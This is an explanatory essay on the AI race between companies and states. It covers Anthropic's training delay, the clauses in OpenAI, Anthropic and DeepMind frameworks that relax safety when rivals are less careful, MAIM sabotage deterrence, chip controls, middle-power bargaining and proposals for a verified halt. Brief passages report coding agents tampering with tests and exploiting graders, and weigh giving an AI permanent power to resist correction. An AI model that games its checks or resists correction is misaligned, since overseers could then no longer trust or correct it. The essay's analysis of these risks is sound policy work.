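Anthropic is now trying a delay of the second kind. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called this "substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six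 to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. Six weeks of progress adds 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index at the old pace, and about 3 at the pace METR found inside Anthropic. Any loss will be visible only when the delayed model comes out.

Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model to develop more capable models for the first 14 days after training it, except for safety, security and alignment research. A company that trained four such models a year would go eight weeks without using its newest model for this work, though it could still use the previous one. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, which would delay each of them longer but put none at a disadvantage to the others.

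Tech Trenches, a critic's blog, doubts that the training delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough to continue. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, so the announcement was only partly new. The blog accepts that some delay probably occurred, because a false statement in a share prospectus can have legal consequences.

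Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not regard the six-week delay as a disaster, but the rise is weak evidence that they welcomed it. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes that day, so many funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of Anthropic's safety policy.

We still do not know what happens when a leading company stops training for six months while its rivals continue. Gan estimates that a follower six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that had stopped completely. That may be some reassurance about China, but it is less reassuring for a company whose closest rivals are already level with it. If AI research is accelerating, a company would also lose more capability from a six-month delay in 2027 than from the same delay in 2025.

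### What companies may do if rivals are less careful

The three leading companies have written rules about when they will hold back a dangerous model. These rules matter most when a competitor is less careful, but all three allow themselves some flexibility in that case.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. For a "Critical" model, it also requires them during development. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, any such change must not increase overall risk.

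That condition could be easy to meet. Once one company has released a model that helps people make biological weapons, a second such model may add little to the danger. Another company could then apply the same reasoning to its own safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the dangerous outcome in their model of the race this way, each cutting safety slightly in response to the others.

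In 2026 OpenAI was stricter than this clause required, pausing twice without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In August it said it would revise the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By the end of November the company was asking for shared standards, partly because it had to choose its own precautions without knowing what its competitors were doing.

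Anthropic has loosened its written safety commitments. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the policy's central promise as a pause in development if those protections were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped that promise. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, it warns that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".

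The Armstrong model can be used to test this argument, although the paper does not use it that way. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, its only rival has 0.7, and enmity is 1. If both compete, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Now suppose the leader promises complete safety and keeps its word. The rival can then win with any safety level below 0.8, so it chooses one just under that and wins, which lowers the chance of disaster to about 20%.

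Adding a third team with a capability of 0.6 reverses the result. Once the leader has dropped out of contention, the third team races against the team at 0.7. Those two are only 0.1 apart, so the chance of disaster is 90%, compared with 80% if the leader had kept competing. Anthropic's argument is therefore wrong in a race between two companies but can be right when there are several close rivals, as there were in 2026.

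Time reported that under the new policy, Anthropic promises to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The promise to delay fits the model's conclusion that a leader with a large lead has the most room for caution. But it would have little effect while several companies are roughly level, because none could be sure it was ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

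Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word when it adopted version 3.0 of the policy. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The training delay in November is some evidence against this, since Anthropic chose it without waiting for its rivals. But a voluntary choice is easier to abandon than a published commitment, and rivals have less reason to rely on it.

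Google DeepMind also made its rules conditional, saying in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It could therefore cite the absence of similar rules elsewhere, while OpenAI could use its clause only after a rival released something dangerous. Semafor reports that the heads of both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

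A conditional rule, such as a promise to slow down if others do, can improve safety when all the companies would prefer to be careful, as in a trust dilemma. But the clauses in these frameworks mostly explain when a company may do less for safety. By August 2026 the frontier companies had signed a joint letter on pacing AI development, though Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

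### When safety work improves the product

The Armstrong model assumes that every bit of safety makes a team slower, but this was not true of one of the most important safety methods so far. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and several co-authors showed how to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, to get it to pursue goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way to those of the original, which was more than a hundred times larger.

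At first, the training made the model worse at some standard tests. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. The method then helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of people. ChatGPT's success drew more money and competitors into AI, so the technique probably sped up the race even though it made individual models better behaved.

Work to stop models from cheating could bring a similar benefit. OpenAI is training its models to be more honest about what they have done and to stop exploiting flaws in the systems that grade them. A coding agent that passes a test by tampering with it is dangerous if it controls something important, and it also serves customers badly, since they want working code. In Amodei's experience, responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers.

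Competition encourages companies to adopt safety measures that earn back their cost, and a follower can copy these as easily as any other improvement. Withholding a model like Mythos, or blocking legitimate biology questions along with dangerous ones, gives a company nothing extra to sell, so a developer under pressure from rivals is more likely to give up such precautions.

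## What a cautious actor can do from behind

A careful company or country that has fallen behind could keep the leader from dominating the world without overtaking it. It could withhold something the leader needs, threaten to sabotage the leader's AI, or make itself too hard to defeat. It could also join the leader on agreed terms, or persuade everyone to stop. Most of these options are open only to governments, since a company that attacked a rival's data centre would be committing a crime.

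### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would try to disable a rival's AI project before the rival gained sole control of superintelligence. They proposed using this threat as the basis for a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state's AI projects would stay exposed enough for the others to disable, so no state would dare to seek a monopoly.

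A state might begin by secretly corrupting a rival's training run, move on to an open cyberattack, and bomb data centres only if the rival carried on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, tie the most serious threats to "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people, so states could keep building ordinary models. A follower would not need good AI to make such threats. IAPS suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to attack, because Russia has no other way to compete.

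The follower would have to notice a dangerous project in time, be able to reach it, and keep the conflict from growing into a war.

Noticing a rival's progress may be the hardest part. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can count chips and data centres, but that new algorithms may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials partly because it owed so much to better methods. A state could also mistake harmless activity for a threat. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might conclude that China was about to build superintelligence, and attack.

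Even with perfect spies, a state would have to decide what to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI's share of AI research grows smoothly, so a leader can cross any line in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. This is a good answer about how the leader would behave, but it helps the follower much less, because the follower still has to decide when to strike.

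Critics also doubt that a victim would know who had attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that clear attribution helps make nuclear deterrence stable, and that MAIM lacks it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if no one could trace the attack. But a victim that guessed wrong might retaliate against an innocent country.

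There is now some evidence that an attacker could reach its targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. More than six months later, one site in each country was still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. AI data centres tend to be much larger, which makes them easier to hit.

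A country with no leading AI company can therefore put data centres out of action for half a year. But the Gulf sites were close to Iran, and a war had already begun. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks work at any distance but may do less damage. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games MIRI reports on, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them.

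MIRI concludes that a delay alone would not deter a state that expects either to rule the world or to be ruled. But a delay could be enough for a close follower, because at the rate of copying that Gan assumes, stopping the leader for six months would cut its lead by about half. Sabotage is therefore better for staying close to the leader than for preventing superintelligence.

The greatest danger is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side ready to start a war over ambiguous intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger, since a frightened state might attack anyway. They would prefer states to discuss their limits beforehand. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends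 building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Writing for IAPS, Oscar Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI by at least six months. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would attack effectively if it expected this, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down if attacked. These numbers are his own judgement, but they show how someone can think each step is likely and still doubt that all three will happen.

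*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but vulnerable enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. Today's companies may be near that level, but a careful developer would want stronger security, because spies who can watch a project can probably steal its model. *Against racing to AGI* adds that deterrence would probably be temporary. As chips and algorithms improve, a state will need less equipment to build dangerous AI, and its rivals will have fewer large targets to watch.

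### Becoming harder to dominate

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which states promise not to attack one another's AI and concentrate on surviving whatever others do with theirs. A state would watch its rivals closely, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and protect its power grids, networks and data centres. He thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first.

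The two strategies conflict. If the United States hid and dispersed its data centres, as Mazarr recommends, China would find it harder to threaten them. China would be safer only if it could protect itself equally well, or if it believed American promises.

Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, with advances in some fields years before others. He concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change his assessment. Frelinger and Mueller make a similar case for resilience but intend their strategy to work whatever course AI takes. Even if a sudden leap overwhelmed most defences, a follower would be no worse off for having hardened its networks and its nuclear forces.

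### Withholding chips and machines

The United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and to the machines that make them, since October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan also limited exports of chipmaking machines in 2023. These controls are mainly a way for the leader to hold back a follower. The Institute for Progress's estimates suggest that the controls have limited China's compute much more than the quality of its models. Smuggling, rented chips and the US decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China have weakened the controls.

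A follower could do the same to the leader only if it controlled something the leader could not replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory they need. None of these countries has tried to slow American AI by withholding its products. China came closest in October 2025, when it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic components contain. It suspended them within weeks, after the United States agreed to suspend an expansion of its own export controls. A follower can evidently bargain this way, though China used its leverage to obtain more technology rather than to slow AI down.

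A chip embargo works slowly because the leader keeps the chips it already has. If its stock would otherwise double every year, an embargo would leave it with half as many chips as it would have had after one year, and a quarter as many after two. That could matter a lot in a long race but would do little in an intelligence explosion lasting six months. The leader could also develop better algorithms or build its own factories. In Sytsma's simulations, strong limits on a leader whose AI progress was self-reinforcing usually failed, even when the follower imposed them early.

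MIRI would combine such limits with deterrence. It suggests that states draw their red lines at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute, which outsiders can monitor more easily than automated research. Governments would then act long before AI became dangerous, but this would also delay some of its benefits.

### Bargaining by middle powers

Countries that supply the chip industry could also trade their products for protection. In a post for Forethought's newsletter, Tom Davidson proposes a plan for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, leaving these countries far behind the United States unless they act.

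In the first stage, middle powers would keep as much economic and military leverage as they could. Above all, they would insist on buying the best American AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. Davidson hopes this alone might keep them prosperous, because companies that sell a general-purpose technology often capture only a small part of its value. Much of the rest would go to factory owners, skilled workers and trusted brands, most of them outside the United States.

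The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how suddenly a government can withdraw such access. Davidson therefore wants middle powers to deter governments from doing so. They could host secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in those companies, and support American foreign policy. If that failed, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China.

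Such a threat would be credible only if the democracies making it could tolerate China as a partner. Carrying it out would strengthen a government they had even less reason to trust, and might help that government dominate them instead. Davidson admits that the idea is far outside normal politics, but he sees no other way to avoid depending on American goodwill. The threat might still work if the US government feared a better-equipped China more than its allies did.

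Hosting data centres has risks too. The United Arab Emirates persuaded the United States to sell it top-of-the-line chips and planned a five-gigawatt complex. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, the planned first tenant, had still not signed a lease after the Iranian strikes. Britain is in a safer region, but a data centre in Taiwan or South Korea would be within easy reach of a hostile neighbour.

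Davidson advises middle powers not to develop frontier AI themselves, because catching up with the United States would be very hard. The history of late entrants such as Thinking Machines supports this advice. A middle power could probably build something useful, but it would still be many months behind the leader and would have spent money it could have used on factories, robots or its share of the chip supply chain. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives compatible advice. It recommends specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, pooling sovereignty with other countries, or using AI from several of them.

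One reader of Davidson's post suggested that Britain could take over Google DeepMind, which is still a British company. But DeepMind depends on its American parent's chips and data centres, so Britain might gain the laboratory without the computing power it needs.

In the second stage, middle powers would insist that American superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become much richer than everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might accept this condition, because conquering its allies is not an important goal and it would gain their cooperation.

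The promise would be hard to make binding. If the United States could retrain, replace or switch off the AI, it could still break its word. Preventing that would mean giving the AI permanent power to resist the US government, which Davidson admits might "seem insane". Inspectors would also have to judge whether people could ever defeat the AI, which he compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. And if the AI turned out to have bad goals, nobody could correct it.

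Davidson suggests asking for smaller concessions now, such as access to the rules that govern AI in the American government and a requirement that military AI obey international law. For a later stage, he mentions "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access. This would be MAIM with the leader's consent, so the allies would not have to find their own way to sabotage the data centres, but the United States would have to agree while it still needed the allies.

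### Joining the leader

A company that is behind could stop competing and help the leader. OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to do this if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The leader would then have one fewer rival and more staff and compute, so it could spend longer on safety.

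The promise left OpenAI to decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI. It also applied only if the rival was ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic are now roughly level, so each could wait for the other to step aside. In the same Charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough.

OpenAI has never used the clause. Its board approached Dario Amodei about a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, after dismissing Sam Altman, but Reuters reported that Amodei declined. That approach arose from a leadership crisis, so it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would give up a race it was losing.

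The promise's present status is unclear, so a rival would be unwise to rely on it. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, a new statement published in April. He wrote instead that there would be periods when OpenAI had to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, interpreted the omission as the end of the promise. But OpenAI still had the original Charter on its website in August, with the clause intact.

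Even a sincere merger could make domination easier, because a project that absorbed its main competitors would face fewer independent checks. Davidson's safeguards against coups would matter more in that case. A merger might also need approval from competition authorities and investors, who funded OpenAI to win customers. Companies could avoid some of these problems by sharing only safety research, but that would not free any of the leader's time.

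### Agreeing to stop

An agreement could reduce the danger without anyone giving up permanently. A verified halt would need a common definition of what had to stop, a way to find the chips, and a way to tell whether people were using them to train forbidden models or to serve customers. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden sites and, as algorithms improved, watch smaller sites.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed part of this. It suggested that developers might agree to limit the yearly rate of progress, and that an international agency should inspect the largest AI projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. Tracking compute and electricity use could help the agency find these projects. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose chips whose location can be verified and AI-assisted data centre inspections, though work on both is at an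 early stage.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI can surpass people. Developers would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough, starting with their ability to monitor a model's behaviour. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants to define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity would give everyone a common number, and OpenAI would use other tests alongside it. Any such limit would have to allow for the fact that developers can greatly improve a model after its main training, a problem MIRI raised in 2025.

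Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would persuade a suspicious government to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. MIRI considers this circular, since a state needs good information about a rival's AI to make the threat, and inspections are supposed to provide that information. States might avoid this problem by starting with chips and large data centres, which they can partly observe without permission.

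Governments have not come close to such an agreement. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after meeting Xi in November 2026 include no known limit on AI research and no inspections. Ten days before the meeting, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call cannot bring about a halt without the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI compute, but its alerts could help members notice danger sooner.

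On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can bring governments together but has no power to make them agree.

Some American legislators want to go further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that it would cover existing systems. The bill has not become law. If it did, it would stop the leading companies without waiting for China to do the same, which could reassure Beijing or give it a chance to take the lead.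 Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

In September OpenAI also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it was safe, and called for international standards (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). Some companies and legislators therefore agree on restricting roughly the same activity that Hendrycks and Khoja would deter by force, but they still have no way to verify that everyone has stopped.

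### How late each option can work

| Option | Who can use it | When it would probably be too late |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips and machines | Countries that supply them | When the leader has enough chips or can make its own |
| Bargaining for access and protection | Middle powers | When the leader no longer needs their products or support |
| Joining the leader | Companies and allied states | When the leader no longer needs their staff or compute |
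| Verified halt | The leading AI powers together | When a hidden project could finish with equipment that inspectors would miss |
| Sabotage | States able to reach the leader's systems | When the leader can block attacks or recover from them quickly |
| Resilience and nuclear retaliation | Any state, but mainly nuclear powers | When the leader can disarm them |

Supply limits and bargaining have to begin years in advance, when they are hardest to justify. A government would be making an ally or its own companies poorer to prevent something that might never happen. A company can join the leader later, but it gets better terms while the leader still values its help. Once AI does most of the research, the leader may still want the follower's chips but have little use for its researchers.

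A crisis might frighten leaders enough to sign a halt. The chip records, inspectors and technical methods needed to verify it would have to be in place already, because no one could assemble them in a few weeks. Verification research is therefore worth funding now, even for governments that do not currently want a halt.

Sabotage could work even after an intelligence explosion had begun, if the follower noticed in time and had prepared its attack. A nuclear power could resist domination for longer, as long as its weapons could survive a first strike. A government that waited for clear proof that it was losing might have only these two options left, neither of which would be available to a company and both of which could lead to nuclear war.
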